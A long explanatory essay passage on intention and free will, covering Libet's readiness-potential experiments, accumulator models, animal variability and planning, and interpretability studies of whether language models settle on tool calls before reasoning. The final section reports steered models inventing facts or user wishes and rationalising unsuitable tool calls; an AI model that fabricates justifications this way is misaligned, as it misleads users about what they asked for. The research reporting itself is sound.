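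In the published version, $I=0.11$, $k=0.5$, $c=0.1$ and the threshold is 0.298. Without noise, the level would rise until the push and the leak balanced at $I/k=0.22$, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move. With noise, the level wanders around 0.22, typically by about 0.1 in either direction, and before long it reaches 0.298. In a stochastic accumulator of this kind, the movement is not settled at any moment before the crossing.

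A harbour where the water rises and falls irregularly, and occasionally spills over the wall, shows why it still produces a ramp. If you averaged the water level across spills at each minute of the hour before them, the average would climb smoothly to the top of the wall, even if nothing had happened an hour earlier to set off the spills. The water often rose partway and fell back, but the average leaves out most of those occasions because no spill followed them.

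The same happens in the accumulator because its level changes gradually, so a level that is high now was probably fairly high a second ago. Once the level has settled into its wandering, its average value $\tau$ seconds before a moment when it stands at the threshold is

$$0.22+0.078\,e^{-0.5\tau}.$$

This gives 0.231 four seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. The real average starts lower and rises more steeply because only the first crossing counts, which the formula ignores. The curve looks as if a process started several seconds earlier, but the individual runs go up and down with no common starting point.

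Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment and chose the model's settings to match how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the average of the model's runs closely matched the readiness potential of 14 participants until 150 milliseconds before the movement. In their view, the threshold crossing is the brain's decision to move now, and it happens at about that point. Their participants reported the urge an average of 152 milliseconds before moving, so the gap Libet found between the decision and the awareness of it nearly disappears.

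They also tested a prediction with a second task, in which a click sometimes interrupted the wait and participants had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity is always wandering towards and away from the threshold, the fastest responses should come when it is already close. As predicted, the EEG had drifted further in the negative direction before the clicks that got the fastest responses than before those that got the slowest. Participants couldn't have been preparing for the clicks, because they didn't know when to expect them.

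Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, added an explanation of the urge itself. In his version, a second threshold lies just below the first, and crossing it signals that a movement is probably about to happen. People use this signal, among other things, to estimate when they felt the urge.

### Is it really noise?

Other models produce a ramp too. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, discuss the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, only the starting level and slope of each trial are random, and activity then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 6,000, a run that starts at 2,000 and rises by 1 unit per millisecond triggers a movement after four seconds.

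In the ballistic model, the start of the trial fixes when the person will move, long before any reported urge. Bogler and colleagues show that this model also fits the waiting times and the shape of the readiness potential. It would also explain the click experiment, since people should respond faster when the line is already near the threshold. They argue that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations on individual trials, and that average curves can't show whether the decision comes early or late, but they don't claim that the ballistic model is correct.

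Bogler and colleagues also object to the common description of the stochastic accumulator as driven by noise. In a single millisecond, a typical fluctuation is almost 30 times as large as the constant push. But fluctuations in opposite directions cancel out, while the push keeps adding up. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the push contributed an average of 0.7 units before the crossing, and the noise an average of zero. They compare this to a strong person leaning on a stuck door while a weak person rattles it. It takes both of them to open the door, but the strong person does most of the pushing. The noise does explain why the person moves after four seconds on one trial and nine on another.

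Some recordings also suggest that noise alone does not explain the brain activity that precedes self-initiated actions. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for moving dots to drift left or right. A correct response earned two pence, but participants could skip a long wait and take one penny instead. The EEG became more similar from trial to trial before these skips than before skips cued by a colour change. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise also decreased as the action approached. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that researchers could use cortical activity to predict lever pulls three to five seconds ahead. Such early signals need not be decisions. They could reflect growing thirst, which would also make a mouse more likely to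 pull a lever for water.

### Interrupting people with a tone

If the readiness potential marks the start of an intention, people should be more likely to say they are preparing to move while the potential is under way. Gavenas and colleagues tested this with 24 participants, who waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they felt like it. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random time. Participants then had to stop themselves from pressing the key and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard the tone.

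Sometimes the tone came too late and participants pressed the key anyway. Gavenas and colleagues counted a press within 200 milliseconds of the tone as a failure to stop and analysed those trials separately. Failures made up 24 per cent of the trials with a tone. Participants said they had been preparing on 27 per cent and that they hadn't on 40 per cent, and they were unsure on most of the rest.

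The EEG analysis used data from the twenty participants who had a visible readiness potential. In the quarter of a second before the tone, the potential was about the same whether or not participants then reported preparing. The Bayes factor was 0.091, which means the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A clear negative drift did appear before the failures to stop. When Gavenas and colleagues combined those trials with the ones on which participants reported preparing, the average also showed a drift. This may explain why some earlier experiments linked the readiness potential to awareness of preparing.

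The result is not decisive. Participants reported preparing on only about 20 trials each, and the direct comparison between those trials and the failures to stop was inconclusive. The result is also compatible with Libet's view that the early part of the readiness potential reflects an *unconscious* decision, since people might be unable to report such a decision even when asked. But the experiment counts against the idea that the potential begins with a decision that people can notice if interrupted.

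Gavenas and colleagues also simulated several models of the experiment. The stochastic accumulator matched the EEG if people based their answers on whether activity rose or fell just *after* the tone. The ballistic accumulator didn't match it under either answering rule they tried. Both rules assume that the answers depend on the activity behind the readiness potential, and the simulations favour the stochastic accumulator only if that assumption is right. When the simulated answers were unrelated to that activity, every model matched the data.

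People may instead have based their answers on a rhythm over the motor cortex, at 12 to 20 cycles per second. When they reported preparing, this rhythm had been weaker before the tone. The difference was significant in one statistical test, but the Bayes factor was close to 1, so the evidence for it is weak.

### How late can you stop?

A readiness potential doesn't commit a person to moving. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, in which a computer monitored participants' brain activity in real time while they prepared to move. Participants could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the stop signal came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If the signal came later, they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement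 of Time* cites an estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett that puts the point of no return later, at 130 milliseconds before movement.

This is evidence against the view that the onset of the potential is a decision the person can no longer revise. But it doesn't support Libet's claim that people can veto a movement during the 150 milliseconds after they become aware of the urge. If the urge comes 200 milliseconds before the movement, Schultze-Kraft's limit leaves almost no time to stop. The two limits may not be comparable, though, because seeing a stop signal and reacting to it takes time, and someone who changes her mind without a signal might be able to stop later.

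There is also evidence that brain activity precedes decisions to stop. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let people choose whether to press a key quickly or hold back briefly, and found that earlier EEG activity predicted which they would do. This is a problem for Libet if he thought that a veto comes from a conscious mind acting on the brain from outside, but not for someone who thinks that deciding to stop is itself something the brain does. In any case, a veto would be a very limited kind of freedom because, as *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* points out, behaving well often requires doing something, not just suppressing bad impulses.

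### Choices with something at stake

People usually have no reason to care exactly when they flex their wrist. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared arbitrary choices with ones that had consequences. Participants chose between pairs of charities. On some trials, their choice affected which charity might receive $1,000. On others, both charities stood to receive the same amount whichever they chose. Maoz and colleagues found a readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered.

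So Libet's findings may not apply to decisions such as whether to take a job. But the experiment doesn't show that consciousness starts those decisions, because they could have earlier causes in the brain that don't show up as a readiness potential. Having a reason to act also doesn't always make the potential disappear. Khalighinejad and colleagues still recorded a typical slow drift before people skipped a long wait for the dots, even though they had a reason to skip, which was to save time. Perhaps the potential depends less on whether people have reasons than on whether they have to choose when to act.

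Planned and arbitrary actions may also involve some of the same brain areas. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), 26 people solved puzzles that required up to four moves while a scanner recorded their brain activity. When they had to work out the moves themselves, they took longer to make the first one, especially in longer puzzles, which suggests that they planned ahead. Working out the moves also produced more activity than following instructions did in some of the areas already linked to simple voluntary movements.

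### When did the intention begin?

The reported time of the urge is a weak point in Libet's argument, because events after the movement can change what people report. Lavazza describes an experiment by Hakwan Lau and colleagues, who applied a magnetic pulse over part of the motor system 200 milliseconds after people had moved. The pulse made people report an earlier time for their intention. William Banks and Eve Isham played a sound between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press it. They seem to have inferred the time of their intention partly from the sound.

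A 60-millisecond delay is too short to account for Libet's 350-millisecond gap. However, measuring the time of an intention differently can reverse the order of events. In one method, tones sound at random, and participants cancel their movement only if they are already preparing it. Few tones should therefore occur shortly before the movements they do make, and the start of this dip shows roughly when preparation becomes noticeable. Gavenas and colleagues note that this usually puts the intention one to two seconds before the movement, which may be earlier than the readiness potential. But the method assumes that people can instantly check whether they are preparing, without disturbing the preparation. Because the estimates are so far apart, a difference of a third of a second is not good evidence about whether the intention or the readiness potential came first.

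A comparison across trials gives another reason for doubt. If the readiness potential caused awareness of the urge to move, people should become aware of the urge earlier on trials where the potential begins earlier. But Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer found that the potential tended to begin later on trials with early awareness. A different signal, which indicates whether the left or right hand is about to move, did begin earlier on those trials. This signal starts later than the readiness potential, so if it causes the awareness, the delay between the cause and the awareness is much shorter.

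Libet's participants also formed a distal intention long before any of these signals, when they agreed to flex their wrists at some point in each trial. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) point out in *The performance of mind* that the participants had already consciously decided to make the movement, and that only their awareness of its exact timing came late. Ruth's case is similar. She decides on Monday to take Friday's train, and on Friday she may step on board without noticing any urge to do so at that moment. Her conscious decision on Monday is still part of the reason she boards.

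The accumulator model can also represent this earlier intention. Bogler and colleagues suggest that one could interpret the model's constant push as a gradual build-up of the intention to move. With the published settings, the average wait before moving is about six seconds. Without the push, and with everything else unchanged, it would be nearly three minutes. On this interpretation, the intention makes the difference to whether a participant moves within a few seconds, and the noise to exactly when. This is only one way to read the model, and nobody has shown that the push corresponds to an intention in the brain.

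A defender of Libet can reply that the distal intention left the exact moment open, and that the *proximal* intention to move now still began unconsciously. That may be true, but people can be settled on doing something before they notice that they are. A driver who brakes for a child intends to stop, even if she becomes aware of this only when her foot is on the pedal. If proximal intentions often work this way, people become aware of them later than they think, but the intentions can still cause their actions.

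### What noise would mean for determinism

Neither Libet's results nor the accumulator model shows whether determinism is true. Predictions that are right 60 or 80 per cent of the time are consistent with both determinism and indeterminism. Compatibilists already accept that decisions have earlier causes, so finding one in the brain gives them no new reason to doubt that people choose.

The noise in the accumulator doesn't show that the brain is undetermined either. Bogler and colleagues distinguish noise that is "objectively random" from noise that is "epistemically random", which seems random only because we don't know its causes. Small differences in the activity of thousands of other neurons could produce the second kind in a fully deterministic brain. Schurger's simulations used pseudo-random numbers, so anyone who knew the seed could have worked out exactly when each run would cross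 the threshold. The average of those runs still had the shape of a readiness potential.

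## How do animals use random variation, and can they plan?

A male house fly chasing a female follows her turns only about 30 milliseconds later, so she is more likely to escape if he can't anticipate them. *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) investigated whether this kind of variation is just noise in a fly's brain or something the brain organises.

Maye and colleagues glued each fruit fly to a small hook in the middle of a drum, where it could beat its wings and try to turn but stayed in place. A meter recorded every attempted turn for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies saw only evenly lit white walls that never changed. Two other groups of 13 had a stripe or a uniform pattern to steer by. The researchers then compared the intervals between turns with those from several random processes.

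| Random process | How it produces turns | How the flies differed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | The chance of a turn is the same at every moment | They had more long intervals |
| Cox process | The chance of a turn itself varies at random | The order of their intervals mattered |
| Branched Poisson process | One random process sets the rate of the next, in a cascade | Their intervals were more strongly related over long stretches |

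Maye and colleagues tested whether order mattered by shuffling each fly's intervals, which keeps their lengths but destroys their sequence. The shuffled versions rarely had the same structure as the originals. For the Cox process, shuffling made no clear difference. Computer forecasts of the turning force were also more accurate when they allowed for nonlinear rules. Maye and colleagues concluded that the variation comes mainly from an unstable nonlinear mechanism in the brain, with some noise added. Such a mechanism can magnify tiny differences, as the baker's transformation does.

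They call the resulting behaviour indeterministic, by which they mean that nobody can predict it exactly, and say the processes behind it "may very well be deterministic". They also claim to have excluded every essentially random model, which is a lot to conclude from 39 flies, especially as the one nonlinear model they built stopped behaving like a fly when they made it unstable enough to match the forecasting result. The evidence against the simpler random processes is better. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a later reanalysis of the recordings, also describes the flies' behaviour as low in randomness.

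### Rewarding pigeons for variety

In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer showed that pigeons will vary what they do to get food. A pigeon pecked eight times on two keys, in any order, and got food if the sequence differed from its previous one. The birds succeeded on more than 90 per cent of trials. Barry Schwartz had earlier found that pigeons failed at a similar task, but he also required exactly four pecks on each key. When Page and Neuringer simulated his task, a computer that chose keys at random succeeded only 29 per cent of the time. Schwartz's pigeons could therefore have failed even if they were varying their pecks quite well.

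In a harder version, each sequence had to differ from all of the last 50. There are $2^8=256$ possible sequences, so a bird that pecked completely at random would succeed with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{50}\approx 0.82.$$

The pigeons still earned food on most trials. Withholding food can make animals vary their behaviour, so Page and Neuringer also gave the birds food on the same pattern of trials as before, whatever they pecked. The birds' sequences then became less varied. In another experiment, pigeons learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. They learned to do the opposite when the meanings of the colours were reversed.

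Pigeons can vary or repeat their behaviour, depending on which is rewarded. Neuringer and Jensen, in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, treat this sensitivity to consequences as one of two characteristics of voluntary acts. But it isn't clear that the birds learn to be unpredictable. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, argue that rewards may just strengthen and weaken many particular responses in turn. A sequence that has just been rewarded won't be rewarded again for a while, so it weakens, while neglected sequences become more likely to be rewarded and grow stronger. This would keep behaviour varied without any bird having learned a general rule to vary.

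Pigeons vary their pecking more when they have to wait between pecks. In an experiment by Morris, fewer than 32 per cent of four-peck sequences met the requirement for variety when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to wait two seconds after each peck. Neuringer thinks this is because remembering earlier pecks interferes with a random process inside the bird. Nergaard and Holth note that delays normally make it harder for animals to learn what earns a reward, which is one reason they doubt that rewards can strengthen variety directly.

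### Rats with an opponent that predicts them

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats play a game much like matching pennies. On each trial, a rat chose the left or right port, and a computer tried to predict its choice from its earlier ones. The rat got a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so random choices would earn a reward half the time. Against a simple opponent, some rats eventually won up to 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that they had learned to predict the computer's predictions.

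A much stronger opponent used machine learning to combine many weak patterns in the rats' choices. Against this opponent the rats won about 48 per cent of the time, and their choices contained few patterns. To find out whether the rats were still learning from their wins and losses, Tervo and colleagues changed the rules without signalling the change, so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated the sequence perfectly would be rewarded on 33 per cent of trials, and a rat that chose at random on about 16 per cent. By their third session, rats that had previously played an opponent of intermediate strength were rewarded on about 24 per cent of trials. Rats that had played the strongest opponent were rewarded on only 14.5 per cent, so they had not discovered the sequence.

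This change seems to involve the anterior cingulate cortex, an area thought to store what an animal has learned about how its surroundings work. When Tervo and colleagues silenced it, rats that had mastered left-left-right did much worse, but rats playing the strongest opponent did as well as before. Suppressing the release of noradrenaline, a chemical signal, in this area let rats that had faced the strongest opponent learn the sequence, and they reached about 22 per cent. Increasing the signal prevented rats that had faced the intermediate opponent from learning it.

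This shows that rats can switch between using what they have learned and ignoring it. They have less control than a person who decides to copy a hidden coin. The person can stop as soon as the game changes, but the rats kept choosing erratically for three sessions when a simple pattern would have earned about twice as much. People can also be random at the wrong time. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players in a competitive game chose more randomly after losing, and that those who did so most were the least successful. Random choice may still be a safe default against a strong opponent.

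None of these experiments shows that an animal's behaviour is physically undetermined, since a pseudo-random generator could produce records that look just as varied. Tervo and colleagues suggest that their rats won slightly less than half the time either because of a small bias or because the brain's pseudo-random generator is imperfect. They add that true randomness "cannot be proven experimentally". *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* describes animals' decisions as partly "inherently stochastic" because they vary in ways that models of behaviour don't capture, but the models may leave out some of the causes. The experiments fit the view of Potter and colleagues that organisms control their own variability, but don't support the further claim that physics leaves room for this.

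### Pressing a lever for the food

An animal can vary its behaviour without aiming at anything. To test whether it acts for the sake of a result, researchers change how much it wants that result and see whether it still acts. In animal research this is called outcome devaluation, and the same test would show whether Mary eats asparagus for her health.

A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it has learned that pressing produces that food. Or pressing may be a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever because food followed pressing in the past. To find out which, a researcher lets the rat eat as much of the food as it wants and then returns it to the lever. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, but just as much as before if pressing is a habit. The lever delivers no food during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn then that pressing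 now leads to something it doesn't want.

In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for different foods. They then ate their fill of one food and had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered anything. They pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other one. A difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments if eating the food beforehand had no effect ($F(1,27)=26.33$, $p<0.001$). All three groups of rats showed this difference, regardless of drug treatment. Being full in general can't explain it, because that would have reduced pressing on both levers.

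Mice can pass the test too. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking another flavour. But the same act can become a habit. Christopher Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed less for a devalued food if they had earned it 100 times, but not 500 times. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017), the lever's appearance signalled that a reward was available, and this also promoted pressing that did not depend on the food's current value.

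Unlike a thermostat, a rat that passes the devaluation test has learned what its act produces, and whether it acts depends on how much it wants that result now. These two states correspond roughly to the belief and desire in Davidson's early theory. But the test doesn't show that the rat was settled on pressing the lever before it did so, and it doesn't involve any plan for later.

### Routes, breakfasts and tools

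Some brain recordings seem to show rats working out a route before they set off. Place cells, which are neurons in a brain region called the hippocampus, fire when a rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate the rat's position from their activity. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from many place cells while rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena with 36 wells. The rats had to keep returning to a home well, whose location changed each day. When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Before the rat went home, these paths tended to lead to the home well, and they matched the route it was about to take better than the one it had just taken.

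This could be planning, but sequences like these don't always represent a future route. Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in a different maze task, such sequences tended to represent places where rats had found food earlier, and did not predict where they would go next. Even when a sequence matches the route the rat then takes, it might represent only a possible path that the rat hasn't yet settled on, just as Ruth can picture the coach journey while she is still deciding between the coach and the train.

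Other experiments test whether animals can prepare for a need they don't have yet. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues had scrub jays, which store food, spend alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. One evening the birds unexpectedly got pine nuts that they could store in either room, and they stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the birds got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog biscuits in the other. They tended to store each food in the room where they didn't get it for breakfast.

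Critics have looked for explanations that don't require the jays to think about tomorrow. The birds may have stored food in one room because they associated it with hunger. That doesn't easily explain the second experiment, because they got breakfast in both rooms. But a tendency to store each food where it had been scarce would explain both experiments. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues published experiments designed to separate this tendency from planning. They tested Eurasian jays, a different species, and found support for neither explanation. The birds spread their food evenly over the available places.

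Ravens seem to plan their use of tools. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later, with the box out of sight, they let the ravens take one object from a tray that included the stone, and brought the box back 15 minutes afterwards. The ravens took the stone and used it about 80 per cent of the time, and also did well after a 17-hour delay. They did similarly well with a token they could exchange for food.

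The main objection is that the stone had led to food many times during training. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a computer model of associative learning, with no representation of the future, could reproduce much of the ravens' behaviour. A simple rule illustrates how. Let $V$ be the value that an object has for the raven and $R$ the value of the food that follows. After each use,

$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,(R-V).$$

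Suppose the stone starts with a value of 0, the food is worth 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After 30 rewarded uses, the stone is worth $1-0.9^{30}\approx0.96$, while an object that has never led to food is still worth 0. A raven that always takes the most valuable object will take the stone, whether the box comes back in 15 minutes, in 17 hours or never.

A better test combines devaluation with a delay, because planning for later should depend on what the animal will want *then*. Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tried this with scrub jays in 2007. They let some jays eat their fill of one food before storing, and then of a second food before retrieving their stores. From the second round on, these jays preferred to store the first food, even though they had just eaten plenty of it. This is stronger evidence of foresight than the ravens' choices, since habit and present appetite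 would both favour the other food. But the jays didn't do this in the first round, so they may have learned from it which food to store, without foreseeing their later hunger.

### Which of these capacities amounts to an intention?

In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a bee that keeps flying towards nectar despite clear evidence of a barrier. A more flexible creature would revise its information and stop trying. O'Brien suggests that this flexibility requires desires separate from the creature's information about the world, and some independence from the desires that biology gave it. Chance alone won't provide this independence. If a computer overrides a built-in desire 80 per cent of the time in a certain state, its designer hasn't fixed what it will do, but it still isn't clear that the computer is in control. Similarly, the fruit flies' variable turns don't show that they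 choose when to turn.

O'Brien then compares a cat with a child. The cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, takes fright and retreats to watch from a distance. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks it would be wrong to take her friend's apple, and decides to leave it. O'Brien supposes that the cat can't see the dog as a *reason* to retreat or recognise that it has more than one option. On a graded account, both are intentional agents, but the child is of a more sophisticated kind. O'Brien tentatively suggests that they share a first-person perspective, in which things look delicious or frightening and this guides what they do.

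*From Freedom From to Freedom To* also treats intentional action as a matter of degree, depending on autonomy, flexibility and control. But it suggests that awareness of the intention may distinguish intentional action from other voluntary behaviour. Such awareness would be hard to establish in a jay, which can't report what it is aware of.

On a stricter account, only agents that can evaluate their reasons have intentions. The child can ask whether being hungry justifies taking the apple, and her friend can criticise her if she gets the answer wrong, but nobody can sensibly criticise the cat in this way. Bratman's planning norms support this account if they apply only to agents that can see that something is wrong with, say, two conflicting plans. Davidson's view is stricter still and implies that rats and ravens have no intentions. He argued in 1982 that a creature can't have beliefs without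 the concept of a belief, which he thought required language.

The strict account is hard to reconcile with ordinary human behaviour. The driver who brakes for a child intends to stop, even though she doesn't evaluate any reasons first. Defenders of the account can reply that she *could* evaluate them, and that this capacity is enough. But then two drivers could brake in the same way, for the same purpose and with the same control, and only the one with the capacity would have an intention, even though neither evaluated any reasons before braking. It seems better to say that both intend to stop, but only one can reflect on whether she should.

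If being settled on an act is enough for an intention, a rat that presses a lever for food it wants probably has a simple proximal intention. The evidence for distal intentions is much weaker. A jay could store food in the evening without being settled on eating it in the morning. A raven's choice of a stone doesn't show that it is settled on opening the box either. Better evidence would come from what the raven does between taking the stone and using it. If it intends to open the box, it should look for another stone when a rival steals the first, and lose interest in stones when it sees someone destroy the box.

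## Do language models settle on an action before they reason about it?

When a raven has taken a stone but not yet used it, researchers have to rely mostly on its behaviour to find out what it has settled on doing. Language models are easier to examine because researchers can record all of a model's internal activity, change it, and run the model again from any point.

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning may help determine the action, as Ruth's deliberation does. But the action might already be fixed when the reasoning starts, much as Libet thought a wrist movement was fixed before the person felt the urge to make it.

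### Where the chance comes in

A language model produces each token in two steps. First, a network with fixed weights uses the text so far to calculate a score for every possible next token. This step involves no randomness. Then separate code, called the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours tokens with high scores.

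Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to play a song, and only two tokens are possible next. One begins a call to a music tool and has a score of 2. The other begins a written reply and has a score of 1. At temperature $T$, the probability of the tool call is

$$P(\text{call})=\frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T}+e^{1/T}}.$$

The probability that the assistant calls the tool is 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.5. In 1,000 runs, it would call the tool about 731 times at the higher temperature and 881 times at the lower, although the network does the same calculation each time. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score.

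Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, because computer chips round numbers, which means the order of addition can change a sum. An ordinary computer gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 from left to right, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which score is higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the two outputs can become very different.

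None of this requires physical indeterminism. The rounding differences have causes, though nobody tracks them, and the sampler normally uses pseudo-random numbers, so the same seed and the same order of addition would give the same output.

The two steps also limit what anyone could find inside a model before it starts to reason. The network has then read only its instructions and the user's request, so its activity is the same in every run, apart from rounding differences. If the assistant calls the tool in 70 runs out of 100, that activity can contain at most a tendency to call it, because nothing in it can distinguish those 70 runs from the other 30.

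### Choosing a rhyme first

The clearest evidence that a model can represent a word before writing it comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found activity that represented "rabbit" and other activity that represented "habit".

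They then changed the activity at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, as the steps of Ruth's journey would change if she were visiting a different city.

The researchers intervened before the line began, so the result shows that the early activity affected what came later. But the result covers only a few words of verse, and two rhymes were present at once, which suggests that the model had candidates at the line break and had not necessarily settled on one.

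### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for something similar before actions. They tested two fairly small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of problems, When2Call and BFCL. Each problem contains a user's request and usually a list of tools, which may not suit the request. The model can call a tool or do something else, such as answer directly or ask for missing information.

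The researchers recorded each model's activity just before the first reasoning token and trained a probe on it. The probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to estimate the probability of a tool call. They measured how well the probe worked with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a random case in which the model went on to call a tool than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

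Before any reasoning, the probes scored over 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test collection, and over 0.90 in the fourth. Probes trained on activity about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning did noticeably worse, but the score rose to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction before the reasoning matched the prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed the outcome in a sizeable minority of cases.

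Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also come from the method, since each probe reads the activity at a single token. A model can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to encode its leaning at every token. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that single-token probes were close to useless for predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, while probes that combined activity from all the tokens so far worked well.

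### Pushing the model the other way

A probe shows only that the activity predicts the action. To test whether it also influences the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues used activation steering. They took the average activity before tool calls and subtracted the average activity before other responses, which gave a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$. Then they changed the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ to

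$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. They tried three strengths in each direction, each time on 100 problems where the model had originally done the opposite. These are the percentages of problems on which its action changed:

| Model and problems | Direction | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
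| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Towards a call | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from a call | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Towards a call | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from a call | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Towards a call | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from a call | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Towards a call | 29 | 52 | 79 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from a call | 9 | 27 | 58 |

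The range in the paper's abstract is 7 to 79 per cent, but two of the weak settings fall below 7 per cent. The number of changed actions also differs slightly between tables, with 49 in this one and 45 in another. Attempts to stop GLM-Z1-9B from calling tools on When2Call had little effect at any strength.

As a control, they steered the model with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. This changed none of the actions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

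In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With strong steering, it reasoned that the tool was for volume but that this might be what the user wanted, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They judged that the steered response invented facts, values or user wishes in 53 of those cases, and that it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds in the other five.

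This is rationalisation in a sense, but the researchers added the vector both while the model read the request and while it wrote, so the vector also acted directly on the reasoning and the final choice. Suppose someone strengthened Ruth's liking for coaches and kept doing so throughout Monday. If she chose the coach, it would not follow that her choice was already settled at breakfast.

The reasoning may have helped to produce the changes, since steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B ran without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool call changed 29 per cent of the model's actions without reasoning and 62 per cent with it. If the early state fixed the action and the reasoning did not affect it, the two figures would probably be similar. Perhaps the push changed the reasoning, which then changed the action, or perhaps the longer text just gave the push more tokens to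 act on.

### A decision or a feature of the problem?

A probe that predicts whether a model will call a tool might be detecting features of the problem rather than a decision. If the user wants a song and the only tool sets the volume, the problem strongly favours not calling a tool. A probe could predict the action from activity that represents "none of these tools fits", even if the model has not yet decided. Similarly, anyone who knows that the coaches are on strike can predict that Ruth will take the train before she has thought about how to travel.

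Models represent facts about the problem early on. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity from before the first token, and it predicted well whether the chain of thought would succeed. The classifier more plausibly detected something like how hard the problem was for that model than a decision, since a model can hardly decide to get a problem right.

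Steering doesn't remove this doubt. If researchers strengthened activity that represented "a suitable tool is available", the model would call tools more often, and its reasoning might well describe an unsuitable tool as suitable. People's beliefs also cause actions without being decisions. Ruth's belief that the train is faster predicts her choice and helps to cause it, but she can hold that belief while still undecided.

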